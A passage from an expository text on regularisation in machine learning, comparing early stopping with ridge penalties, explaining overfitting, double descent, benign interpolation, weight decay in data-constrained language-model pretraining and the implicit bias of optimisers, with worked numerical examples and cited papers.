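Two later papers seem to disagree about whether early stopping works better than an explicit penalty. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gradient descent with early stopping dominates ridge regression. *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) concludes that the best explicit penalty can be nearly efficient, unlike the best early stop.

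The mango example shows how both can be right. As before, there are sixteen mangoes and a noise variance of 0.10, and the eigenvalues are 0.09 for ripeness and 0.01 for contrast. Suppose fresh mangoes vary by the same amounts. The table gives the expected excess loss over the best weighted sum, with the best possible λ and the best possible stopping time:

| True coefficients (ripeness, contrast) | Ridge | Early stopping | Full fit |
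|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0097 | 0.0101 | 0.0125 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.0081 | 0.0076 | 0.0125 |

When the ripeness and contrast coefficients are equal, λ = 0.00625 is ideal for both directions, but the ideal stopping time is about 30 for ripeness and 96 for contrast, so any single time is a compromise. When the contrast coefficient is 0.5, the ideal stopping times are nearly the same, at 30 and 34, but the ideal values of λ are 0.00625 and 0.025. Each method works well when the true coefficients fit the prior it implies.

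Stark and Steinberger assume a version of the first row, in which the true coefficients are random and uncorrelated, with equal variance. Their benchmark is ridge regression with the ideal penalty, λ\* = σ²p/(nτ²), where p is the number of coefficients and τ² is the expected sum of their squares. If the noise and the coefficients are also normally distributed, no method has a lower average error. They define efficiency as coming arbitrarily close to this benchmark.

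The error of unpenalised gradient descent provably stays strictly above the benchmark at every stopping time, except in degenerate cases, such as when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. If the objective includes the penalty λ\* and the learning rate is small enough, the error falls at every step and approaches the benchmark, so stopping early only reduces accuracy. The error may not fall at every step if the true coefficients lie along the direction in which the inputs vary most.

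Wu and colleagues make weaker assumptions about the true coefficients and stronger ones about the inputs. The outcomes must again be a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the signal cannot be arbitrarily strong relative to the noise. Once the inputs are rotated and rescaled to be uncorrelated, their components must be independent and have few extreme values. The benchmark is ridge regression with any non-negative λ on the same problem. One method "dominates" another if its excess loss is never more than a constant factor larger than the other's and is sometimes smaller by a factor that is a power of the sample size n. Wu and colleagues don't give a numerical value for the constant, and it can exceed 1.69.

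The power-of-n advantage appears when the true coefficients are concentrated in the strong directions. Wu and colleagues study families of problems in which the i-th eigenvalue is at most of order i^(−a) and r measures how concentrated the coefficients are. With a good stopping time, the excess loss of gradient descent falls at least as fast as n^(−2ar/(1 + 2ar)), the best worst-case rate that any method can achieve. For r above 1, each family contains problems on which ridge regression cannot improve faster than n^(−2a/(1 + 2a)), whatever the λ. With a = 2 and r = 3, these two exponents are −0.92 and −0.80. This limit of ridge regression, which statisticians call *saturation*, arises because ridge leaves a share of about λ/s unfitted even in a strong direction. Lowering λ reduces that share but admits more noise in the weak directions.

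The two papers therefore do not conflict. A stopped run whose error is always 4% above that of the ideal penalty fails Stark and Steinberger's test but passes the one used by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues note that, under the equal-variance assumption, the two methods improve at the same rate when both are well tuned. The better method depends on where the true coefficients lie, which a practitioner seldom knows, and on how much the last few per cent of accuracy matters.

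The ranking also depends on the optimiser. Wu and colleagues compared full-batch gradient descent with single-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, and found that neither is better on every problem. They constructed problems with one strong direction and at least n² very weak ones. On these problems, full-batch gradient descent has an excess loss of at least order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, while the stochastic version achieves order (log n)/n. Large language models typically make about one pass over their data, so a theorem about stopping full-batch training would not necessarily apply to them even if they were linear.

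### Classification with noisy labels

Training to the end gave a somewhat worse model in the regression examples, but in classification it can give an arbitrarily bad one. *Logistic regression* passes a weighted sum z through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to give a probability. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

Suppose the shopper records many more properties of each mango than there are mangoes. Some weighted sum then perfectly separates the good mangoes in the record from the bad ones, even those that were good or bad by chance. Doubling all its weights moves every predicted probability closer to the recorded outcome and lowers the training loss, so the loss has no minimiser. Gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction converges to the one that separates the two groups by the widest margin.

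The growing confidence increases the loss on new mangoes. If a kind of mango is good 80% of the time, a model that predicts 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.50 on it. A prediction of 0.99 raises this to 0.93, and 0.9999 raises it to 1.84. As the predicted probability approaches 1, the expected loss goes to infinity.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analysed this setting for normally distributed inputs. They assumed that the problem is *well specified*, meaning that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities. That setting is the ideal model, with the lowest population loss of any function, inside or outside the class. For every such problem with a finite signal strength, if the stopping time is ideally chosen, the excess logistic loss and the excess classification error both go to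 zero as the sample grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones on average.

When the inputs have at least as many independent directions as there are examples, training without early stopping makes the population logistic loss diverge and leaves an error in the predicted probabilities that does not vanish. The stopped model is then closer to the ideal model than the fully trained one is, so a property of the ideal model that depends on average predicted probabilities is more likely to hold for the stopped model.

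The evidence about wrong classifications is narrower, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which side of 0.5 a prediction falls on. Wu and colleagues studied a class of problems in which only a few directions affect the outcome and the total number of directions is of order n log n, many times the number of training examples, n. They proved that every model that classifies all the training examples correctly has an excess error of at least order 1/√(log n), which falls by only about 30% when the number of examples goes from a thousand to a million. Early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. In other settings, the widest-margin model classifies well despite fitting noisy labels, so training until the model fits every label does not always make classification worse.

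In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 input variables, the logistic loss and classification error on fresh data were both low at a suitable stopping time and rose as training approached interpolation.

A weight penalty gives similar protection. Wu and colleagues say that their proofs for early stopping adapt easily to logistic regression with a squared penalty. They also show that the two methods loosely match for any convex loss whose gradient changes smoothly. If λ = 1/t and the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², the stopped weights and the penalised weights point in directions at most 45° apart, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. On separable data, the distance between the two sets of weights shrinks to zero under a common condition, but they also give a dataset of two examples for which it grows without limit.

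### Comparing an unfinished run with a penalised optimum

The 45° bound rests on an inequality that holds at every step of training. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, developed inequalities of this type into a general method. Let L be the training loss, w₀ the starting weights and w_T the weights after T steps with learning rate η. Then, for any comparison weights z,

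L(w_T) − L(z) ≤ (‖w₀ − z‖² − ‖w_T − z‖²) / (2ηT).

If the loss is convex and the learning rate is small enough, each training step reduces the squared distance to z by at least 2η times the amount by which the new loss exceeds L(z). The loss never rises during training, so that excess is at least L(w_T) − L(z) at every step. Adding up the T steps gives the inequality.

A penalised optimum ŵ satisfies a similar inequality by definition:

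L(ŵ) − L(z) ≤ λ(‖z‖² − ‖ŵ‖²).

Paik and colleagues used the resemblance to show how close a stopped run comes to minimising a penalised loss. If training starts from zero and λ = 1/(ηT), then L(w_T) + (λ/4)‖w_T‖² lies between the minimum of the loss with penalty coefficient λ/4 and its minimum with coefficient λ. For example, suppose a single coefficient has s = 0.1 and ŵ = 1, where ŵ is now the unpenalised fit. After time 10, the stopped run's value is 0.0168, between the two minima of 0.0167 and 0.0333. In their regression experiments, gradient descent also stayed close to the lower limit.

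This method is a fairly general way to extend results about penalised optima to unfinished runs. Many proofs about a penalised optimum use only the fact that its penalised loss is no higher than that of some comparison model, and these proofs can often be repeated using the inequality for w_T. The method doesn't work for proofs that need the gradients of the loss and the penalty to balance exactly, because in a stopped run they generally don't.

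Paik and colleagues applied the method to linear, logistic and Poisson regression (a model for counts). With d inputs and comparison weights of length at most b, ridge regression and early stopping both have an excess loss at most of order b√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The proof allows the model to be misspecified but treats the inputs as fixed, so it covers new outcomes at the training inputs, not entirely new examples. Sharper analyses of some well-specified problems give a rate of d/n. In the experiments, the lowest errors of the two methods were close in all cases, and neither method was consistently better.

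The same approach covers optimisers that use other measures of distance. For example, exponentiated gradient descent multiplies a list of probabilities by exponential factors and rescales them to sum to 1. If the loss is linear in the probabilities, stopping after T steps gives exactly the optimum under a KL penalty with λ = 1/(ηT).

These inequalities need a convex loss and steps that use the whole dataset. Paik and colleagues leave stochastic gradients and non-convex losses to future work. For a neural network, the claim that early stopping acts like a weight penalty therefore remains an analogy, supported by the linear calculation and by practical experience.

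### Choosing when to stop

The favourable theorems usually assume a stopping time that nobody could compute from the data. In the logistic regression result, training stops when the model's loss reaches that of a simplified version of the true weights, so Wu and colleagues describe the procedure as "not a practical algorithm". Paik and colleagues' stopping time depends on the noise level and the length of the comparison weights. Ali and colleagues found the best stopping time for least squares difficult to derive even when the noise and signal strengths are known, whereas the best ridge penalty in their setting has a simple formula.

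In practice, people measure the loss on held-out examples during training and keep the model with the lowest loss. This takes little extra computation, since a single run passes through every stopping time. A poorly chosen stopping time can lose much of the benefit. In the mango example with equal coefficients, stopping at time 30 instead of 95 raises the expected excess loss from 0.0101 to 0.0118, not far below the 0.0125 of a full fit.

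The stopping time also depends on which examples happen to be held out, so a theorem about a stopping time fixed in advance does not strictly cover the model selected this way.

Stark and Steinberger add a penalty to the objective so that they don't have to choose a stopping time. They estimate the noise variance and the signal strength from the training data, then use these estimates to compute λ\*. Together, these steps take roughly as much computation as fitting one ridge regression. Training can then continue for as long as computing resources allow. Their guarantee still depends on the assumption that the true coefficients do not favour the directions in which the inputs vary most or least.

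## Overfitting, and how much regularisation prevents it

*Overfitting* is fitting the training data more closely in a way that raises population loss. The definition compares two models, such as two checkpoints from one training run or two models trained on the same objective with different values of λ. The model with the lower training loss is overfitted relative to the other if its population loss is higher. A gap between training and population loss is not enough to show overfitting, because almost every trained model has one and a change can widen it while still lowering population loss.

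People often use the same word for interpolation, memorisation and failure on a changed distribution, but each of these can occur without the others.

The mango shopper's weighted sum overfits when it moves from the penalised optimum to the training-loss minimiser, which lowers the training loss from 0.10 to 0.09 but raises the population loss from 0.13 to 0.15. This happens even though the minimiser does not fit the sixteen training mangoes exactly, its three parameters cannot store sixteen records, and the fresh mangoes come from the same market as the training ones.

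Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly. If mangoes cost exactly three euros a kilo, a straight line fits every recorded price and will fit every future one.

A model memorises when it retains particular training examples. Suppose the shopper's model uses the best weighted sum for every mango except one in the records, for which it outputs the recorded outcome. If the measurements have enough decimal places, no new mango will match that one, so the population loss stays the same. The model still does not fit the other fifteen mangoes exactly.

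The Bayes optimal predictor for this market may fail badly when a new supplier brings a variety that stays green when ripe. The predictor cannot have overfitted, because it does not depend on the training data.

### Double descent

Under squared error, a model's expected population loss is the sum of irreducible noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is how far the average model over many random training sets is from the best predictor, and variance is how much the model changes from one training set to another. In the classical account, a larger model class has less bias but more variance, so the population loss first falls and then rises as the class grows.

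Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test loss can fall again after overfitting has raised it. They fitted weighted sums of N random wave-shaped functions to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, without a penalty. When several sets of weights fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. As N grew, test loss at first followed the classical curve, falling and then rising. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every example and was useless for classifying new digits. With still more functions, the loss fell below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called *double descent*.

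A small neural network behaved similarly. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs for each, it had 40,000 numbers to fit, and the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. ImageNet has about a million images in a thousand classes, so by the same count a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate it. Belkin and colleagues pointed out that many networks used on ImageNet were smaller than this, so the classical curve described them better. A network with very many parameters may therefore still be short of the peak.

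The peak occurs because noise gives the fitted coefficients a variance of σ²/(ns) along a direction where the training inputs have variance s. When the number of examples is close to the number of coefficients, the inputs hardly vary in some directions, so an exact fit requires very large coefficients there. With far fewer examples, the inputs don't vary at all in those directions, and the fit with the smallest weights sets those coefficients to zero. With far more examples, the inputs vary substantially in every direction, so the variance of the coefficients is small.

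### What a tuned penalty removes

The peak can also appear as the amount of data grows. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, give an example with 500 independent inputs of variance 1, a noise variance of 0.25, and true coefficients whose squares sum to 1. Standard formulas (a large-sample approximation for the last column) give these expected excess losses over the best weighted sum:

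| Training examples | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 2.40 | 0.43 |
| 490 | 13.6 | 0.40 |
| 550 | 2.55 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

A model that always predicts zero would have an excess loss of 1. Without a penalty, increasing the training set from 250 to 490 examples makes the loss eighteen times as large, but with the best penalty, more data always lowers the loss.

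Nakkiran and colleagues proved this for normally distributed inputs with equal variance in every direction. If the objective uses total rather than average squared error, the best λ is dσ²/‖w\*‖², where d is the number of inputs and ‖w\*‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. In the example, this is 125 for every sample size. At that λ, the excess loss is the expected sum, over all directions, of σ²/(g + λ), where g is the total squared variation of the training inputs along a direction. Another training example can increase the values of g but never reduce them, so the sum cannot rise. The theorem holds for every set of true coefficients and every sample size, and also for any fixed penalty larger than the best one. A similar theorem shows that larger models are never worse, where a model's size is the number of random combinations of the inputs it uses.

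The guarantee can fail when the noise differs between inputs. In a counterexample by Nakkiran and colleagues, 98% of examples contain only a clean input and have outcome 1, while the other 2% contain only a noisy input and have outcome +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best λ for each sample size, the expected loss is below 8.157 for one training example but above 8.179 for two. The best λ would be large for the noisy input and zero for the clean one, but the same λ applies to both.

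Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that tuned ridge regression never gets worse with more data when the inputs are normally distributed with unequal variances and the noise is constant. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (Patil and Du, 2023) proves a version of this for the limit in which the numbers of inputs and examples grow in proportion. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the result to test data from a different distribution, if λ is the best value for that distribution. It also proves that the loss of a badly tuned ridge regression can rise and fall.

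There is no such theorem for neural networks, but Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments. They trained five-layer image classifiers of many widths on the CIFAR-100 dataset. With little or no weight decay, test error had a peak. With the best decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily as width increased, though no single value was best for all widths. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that theorists can characterise the peak rigorously in linear regression and some related models but still lack a complete theory.

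### When fitting the noise does little harm

Past the peak, a model can fit noisy outcomes exactly and still predict well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) analysed when this happens for the exact fit with the smallest weights.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 examples, and the outcome depends on one strong input of variance 1, plus noise of variance σ². There are also 10,000 irrelevant weak inputs, each of variance 0.0001, which the model uses to fit whatever the strong input doesn't explain. Because there are so many weak inputs, each example has a nearly unique pattern of them, and the model can fit the noise in one example with little effect on its predictions for others. On fresh data, the weak inputs add an error of only about 1% of σ². They also act like a ridge penalty on the strong input's coefficient, with λ = 10,000 × 0.0001/100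 = 0.01, which shrinks it by about 1%. The remaining random error in that coefficient adds another 1% of σ².

This works only if the weak inputs far outnumber the examples and their total variance is small compared with n times the variance of the strong input. If the weak inputs each had a variance of 0.01, together they would act like a penalty of λ = 1 and halve the strong coefficient. If all inputs have the same variance, most of the signal is lost, which *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) describes as the signal "bleeding out" across too many features. With 500 examples and 50,000 equally strong inputs, the exact fit with the smallest weights recovers on average only 1% of each true coefficient.

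Many papers call the favourable case *benign overfitting*. By the definition used here, it is interpolation with little or no overfitting.

The favourable results depend on strong assumptions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that they generally fail when the expected outcome is not a weighted sum of the inputs, even if the variances are favourable. *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) states that the strongest guarantees assume inputs built from independent random variables. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the theory as far less developed outside linear regression, even for linear classification. The results also depend on the loss, because fitting every noisy label makes the logistic loss on new data diverge.

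### Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

Large language models usually make about one pass over their training text, so they have little opportunity to overfit. This may change because web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite these figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and ask how best to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They used AdamW to train models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, and measured loss on 4 million held-out tokens.

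The first experiments used the customary weight decay of 0.1, with the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes over the data) tuned for each model size. With more epochs, the validation loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell and then rose, while its training loss kept falling. Increasing the model size also stopped helping, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one.

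The evidence that the larger model was overfitting is weaker. The two models' losses differed by at most about 0.02, and repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter model varied with a standard deviation of 0.008. However, the smaller model also had a slightly lower loss with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The larger model had only 16 layers, against 24 for the smaller one, so size was not the only difference. When Kim and colleagues trained every model for four epochs, larger models had lower training loss but higher validation loss, as overfitting would produce.

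They then tuned the weight decay together with the other two settings:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

The loss now fell steadily with size, closely following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The tuned 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, already below 3.75, the usual recipe's best loss at any size. The 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model, obtained by fitting a curve with three free constants to four models. Repeating the estimate with three random seeds changed it by at most 0.02, but this doesn't show that the curve holds for much larger models.

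Weight decay has to be tuned separately for each model size. When Kim and colleagues used the 150-million-parameter model's best value, 0.8, for all sizes, the loss no longer fell steadily as models got larger. Runs with strong decay had a higher loss than the others for most of training and a lower one only near the end, so someone comparing unfinished runs could choose too little decay.

#### Ensembles need less weight decay

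Kim and colleagues also tested *ensembles*, which combine the predictions of several independently trained models. As they added more 300-million-parameter members, the loss approached an estimated 3.34, and three members were enough to beat the 3.43 estimated for a single infinitely large model. These members used the settings that were best for a single model, and training each for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the 3.34 estimate to 3.27.

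These new settings make each member worse on its own. But averaging cancels errors that differ between members, which removes some of the harm from overfitting. Kim and colleagues also suggest that members that fit the data more closely may learn different features of it. The best regulariser therefore depends on how the model will be used, and a penalty tuned for a single model can be too strong for an ensemble member.

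Combining larger models with larger ensembles gave an estimated limit of 3.17. The usual recipe would need about 5.2 times as much text to match this limit, and about 2.3 times as much to match the limit for a tuned single model, both estimated by interpolation. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the tuned single model.

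Stronger weight decay did not help in every setting. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, training for more epochs and using ensembles improved accuracy, but weight decay did not.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similarly large effect with half as much text. For a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to a tuned value reduced the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words, had seemed better than ordinary models when text was scarce, but much of this apparent advantage came from giving the ordinary models too little regularisation. The diffusion model's loss was originally 3.60, against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong decay in both, the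 losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so this doesn't show that ordinary models are better.

Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary models on masked copies of the text as well as the originals. This lowered the loss further, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest. They estimate that training on about 1.3 times as much text would give the same improvement.

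### When strong weight decay is worth its cost

Strong weight decay makes models worse when they see each token only once. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. With a single epoch, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. This is expected if a penalty helps mainly by shrinking the gap between training and population loss, since every batch in a single pass is new data.

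To model repetition, Lovelace and colleagues added an overfitting term to the Chinchilla formula described earlier. Its simplest form is

P × (epochs − 1) × parameters/unique tokens.

The coefficient P falls from 0.023 at a weight decay of 0.1 to 0.007 at 1.0, a reduction of about 70%. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 100 million tokens, this reduces the term containing P from about 0.40 to 0.12. But the formula's constant, which estimates the irreducible loss, rises from 1.84 to 2.05. At a decay of 3.0, P falls to 0.0008, but the constant rises to 2.79.

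A more detailed form of the law, in which each extra epoch does more harm than the last, predicts when stronger decay becomes worthwhile. The table shows the training compute, in arithmetic operations, above which each setting overtakes the next weaker one:

| Weight decay | 100M unique tokens | 200M unique tokens | 400M unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (from 0.1) | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
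| 1.0 (from 0.5) | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3.0 (from 1.0) | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | not in the range studied |

For scale, training a billion-parameter model for six epochs on 250 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations. The best weight decay falls with more unique text and rises with compute, because extra compute goes into larger models or more repetition, which both increase overfitting.

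Lovelace and colleagues tested these predictions by training models with the law's recommended size and number of epochs for each decay. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. With 250 million unique tokens, the predicted crossover between decays of 0.1 and 1.0 was at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Near that budget the perplexities were close, at 23.4 for the weaker decay and 22.9 for the stronger. At 10¹⁹ operations they were 23.1 and 20.3. With 500 million tokens, weaker decay was slightly better near the predicted crossover of 10¹⁹ operations (18.5 against 18.8), but stronger decay was clearly better at 3 × 10¹⁹ (16.6 against 18.2).

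These crossovers may not hold for other training setups. Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate for every decay value, although the best learning rate can depend on the decay. They also kept each decay value constant across model sizes and epoch counts, but Kim and colleagues had found that larger models need more decay.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, published a remedy for this in October. They searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of model size, data size and epoch count, and fitted a formula to the results. The recommended decay is proportional to

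(unique tokens)^(−0.87) × (parameters)^0.40 × (epochs)^0.66.

Doubling the unique text therefore cuts the decay by 45%, while doubling the model size raises it by 32% and doubling the epochs raises it by 58%. The fall with more data is close to the 1/n rule for ridge regression. The decay values are not comparable with those above because Baron and colleagues used a different optimiser, Muon.

On 100 million tokens, a recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations and got worse with more compute. A newer recipe, with better-scaled settings and ensembling, reached 3.27 at the same budget and less than 3.20 at 10²⁰. The improvement of over 0.15 between the two recipes' lowest losses therefore includes the effect of ensembling. With the better-scaled settings but no ensembling, the loss was well below that of the older recipe but still rose at the highest budgets.

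That rise does not contradict the theorems about tuned ridge regression, even if they are applied here by analogy. The theorems assume the best λ for every problem, whereas Baron and colleagues predicted the weight decay from smaller runs. They suggest that the recipe without ensembles had to extrapolate too far in model size or epochs. It remains unclear whether a better weight decay would have removed the rise.

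### Choosing among finished models

Choosing the model with the best validation score also fits the validation set. Suppose that 100 models are equally good, and that each one's validation score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will then be too high by about 2.5 points on average. With 10 models the figure is 1.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. A standard deviation of one point is realistic, since a model with 80% accuracy would have it on a validation set of 1,600 questions.

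Models usually answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated, which means that picking the best scorer inflates the winner's score less. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the winner's score is only 1.25 points too high.

If the models are equally good, choosing the winner does no harm, but its score is too high. If they differ, choosing usually helps. For example, if true quality also varies with a standard deviation of one point and the errors are independent, the winner of 100 scores about 3.5 points above the average, and half of that lead reflects higher true quality. But selection can also make the result worse. If 99 candidates have a true accuracy of 79% and one has 80%, the best score among the 99 will be about 81.5% on average, so the search will usually reject the best model. The model it selects then fits the validation set better than the rejected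 one but has a higher population loss, as in ordinary overfitting.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that the effect of overfitting in model selection can be as large as the differences in performance between learning algorithms. They argued that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. The usual safeguard is a separate test set that isn't used to make any choices. Tuning a single λ over a few values carries less risk than searching over hundreds of combinations of settings.

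Kim and colleagues ran no benchmarks until they had chosen their recipes by validation loss. Models with lower validation loss then did better on average on three question-answering benchmarks, and the best ensemble beat the best model from the usual recipe by 9%. Luck in choosing among settings is too small to explain their gain in validation loss. If thirty settings were equally good and their measured losses varied with a standard deviation of 0.008, the best would look only about 0.017 better than it was. Tuning the weight decay lowered the loss by nearly 0.3.

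Xu and colleagues' smallest model improved by only 0.006, which is less than the variation between runs that Kim and colleagues measured. Xu and colleagues therefore compared runs with matching random seeds, and masking helped for all five seeds at every model size. It also lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.020 on a dataset they had not used for tuning, which was mostly computer code.

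## Which solution training picks when many fit equally well

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data exactly in many ways. Which solution training finds depends on the optimiser's *implicit bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well when the loss has no explicit penalty.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a model predicts x × (first input) + y × (second input), and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and outcome 5. Every pair (x, y) with x + 2y = 5 fits the example exactly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−3, 4).

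The gradient of the loss ½(x + 2y − 5)² is (x + 2y − 5) × (1, 2), so each step of gradient descent moves the parameters by a multiple of (1, 2), the inputs of the training example. A run that starts at (0, 0) can only reach points of the form (c, 2c). The only such point that fits the data is (1, 2), because c + 4c = 5 gives c = 1. The run converges to (1, 2) for any learning rate η between 0 and 0.4, because each step multiplies the error x + 2y − 5 by 1 − 5η, which shrinks it. With η = 0.1, the run passes through (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 1.5) on its way to (1, 2).

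This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Every solution has the form (1 + 2k, 2 − k) for some k, so its sum of squares is 5 + 5k², which is lowest at k = 0.

The argument extends to any number of equations. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the only exact fit that is also such a sum is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent from zero therefore returns the same model as ridge regression with a vanishing λ, where the penalty only chooses among exact fits. As with the two colour sensors, the result depends on the starting point. From (2, −1), gradient descent ends at (3, 1).

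The result also depends on the optimiser. With very small steps from zero, three simple optimisers reach three different solutions:

| Optimiser | Solution | Quantity it minimises | Prediction for inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Sum of squares | 1 |
| Equal-sized steps against the sign of each gradient | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute value | 1.67 |
| Changing only the parameter with the steepest gradient | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute values | 0 |

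Trained networks show differences of this kind too. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) compares runs at the same training loss, to separate which solution an optimiser reaches from how fast it gets there. Most differences between learning rates disappeared in this comparison, but differences remained between optimisers that rescale gradients to different degrees. In an image classifier, the amount of rescaling changed which examples had a high loss.

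### The widest margin, reached slowly

When gradient descent fits logistic regression to separable data, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the widest margin, as noted in the section on early stopping. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this and derives the rate. An example's *margin* here is its weighted sum, with the sign reversed for the negative class. Let ŵ be the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every example a margin of at least 1. After t steps, the weights are ŵ × log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset.

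This happens because an example's loss falls exponentially as its margin grows. Once the weights have reached 10ŵ, an example with a margin of 1 under ŵ contributes about e^(−10) to the gradient, while one with a margin of 2 contributes about e^(−20), or 22,000 times less. Only the examples nearest the boundary still move the weights, so they determine the final direction.

Unlike in least squares, the starting weights do not affect the limiting direction, but training approaches it very slowly. The distance from that direction falls roughly as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, while the training loss falls as 1/t. Reducing the loss from a thousandth to a millionth therefore only about halves the remaining distance. A theorem about the widest-margin model may describe a real run poorly even when the run's loss is tiny.

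Soudry and colleagues also point out that Adam has a different implicit bias. They cite an earlier result that a squared penalty gives the widest-margin direction as its coefficient goes to zero, but generally not if the coefficient stays above zero.

### A case that no norm explains

In both of these examples, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising a *norm*, a measure of the size of the weights. Perhaps no norm describes the implicit bias of neural networks, though many researchers hoped one would. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a counterexample in a matrix with only four entries.

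In a two-by-two matrix, the top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and training must fill in the top-left entry, z. The model computes the matrix as a product of two or more matrices. Any value of z fits the three known entries. The common norms, including the nuclear norm, are smallest at z = 0, and every norm goes to infinity as z does. Yet training drives z towards infinity with probability at least one half over the random starting weights.

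The reason is the determinant, which is z × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 at any exact fit. In the idealised training that Razin and Cohen analyse, with infinitesimal steps and matching sizes across the layers at the start, the determinant never changes sign. A run that starts with a positive determinant can therefore approach an exact fit but never reach one. When the two known 1s are nearly right and the bottom-right entry is within 0.01 of zero, a positive determinant requires z to be at least about 100 in absolute value.

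As every norm grows, the matrix gets closer to rank 1. With z = 100 and the other entries exactly right, its singular values are about 100 and 0.01. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that minimising rank may describe the implicit bias of such models better than minimising a norm.

This example also shows that the implicit bias and a vanishing weight penalty can select different models. As the coefficient of a squared penalty on the factors goes to zero, the penalised optimum approaches z = 0 at any depth, whereas training without the penalty goes to the opposite extreme. For least squares started from zero, both methods select the same model. A result proved for the limit of weak weight decay therefore may not hold for training without weight decay.

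### Weight decay that is later switched off

If weight decay stops partway through training, the final phase minimises only the training loss. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) showed in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* that the earlier decay can still change which exact fit the run reaches.

Take x + 2y = 5 again, but store x and y as products of two weights each. Start one weight of each pair at zero and the other at √2, so that both products start at zero. With very small steps, the products always satisfy

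x = s × sinh θ and y = s × sinh 2θ,

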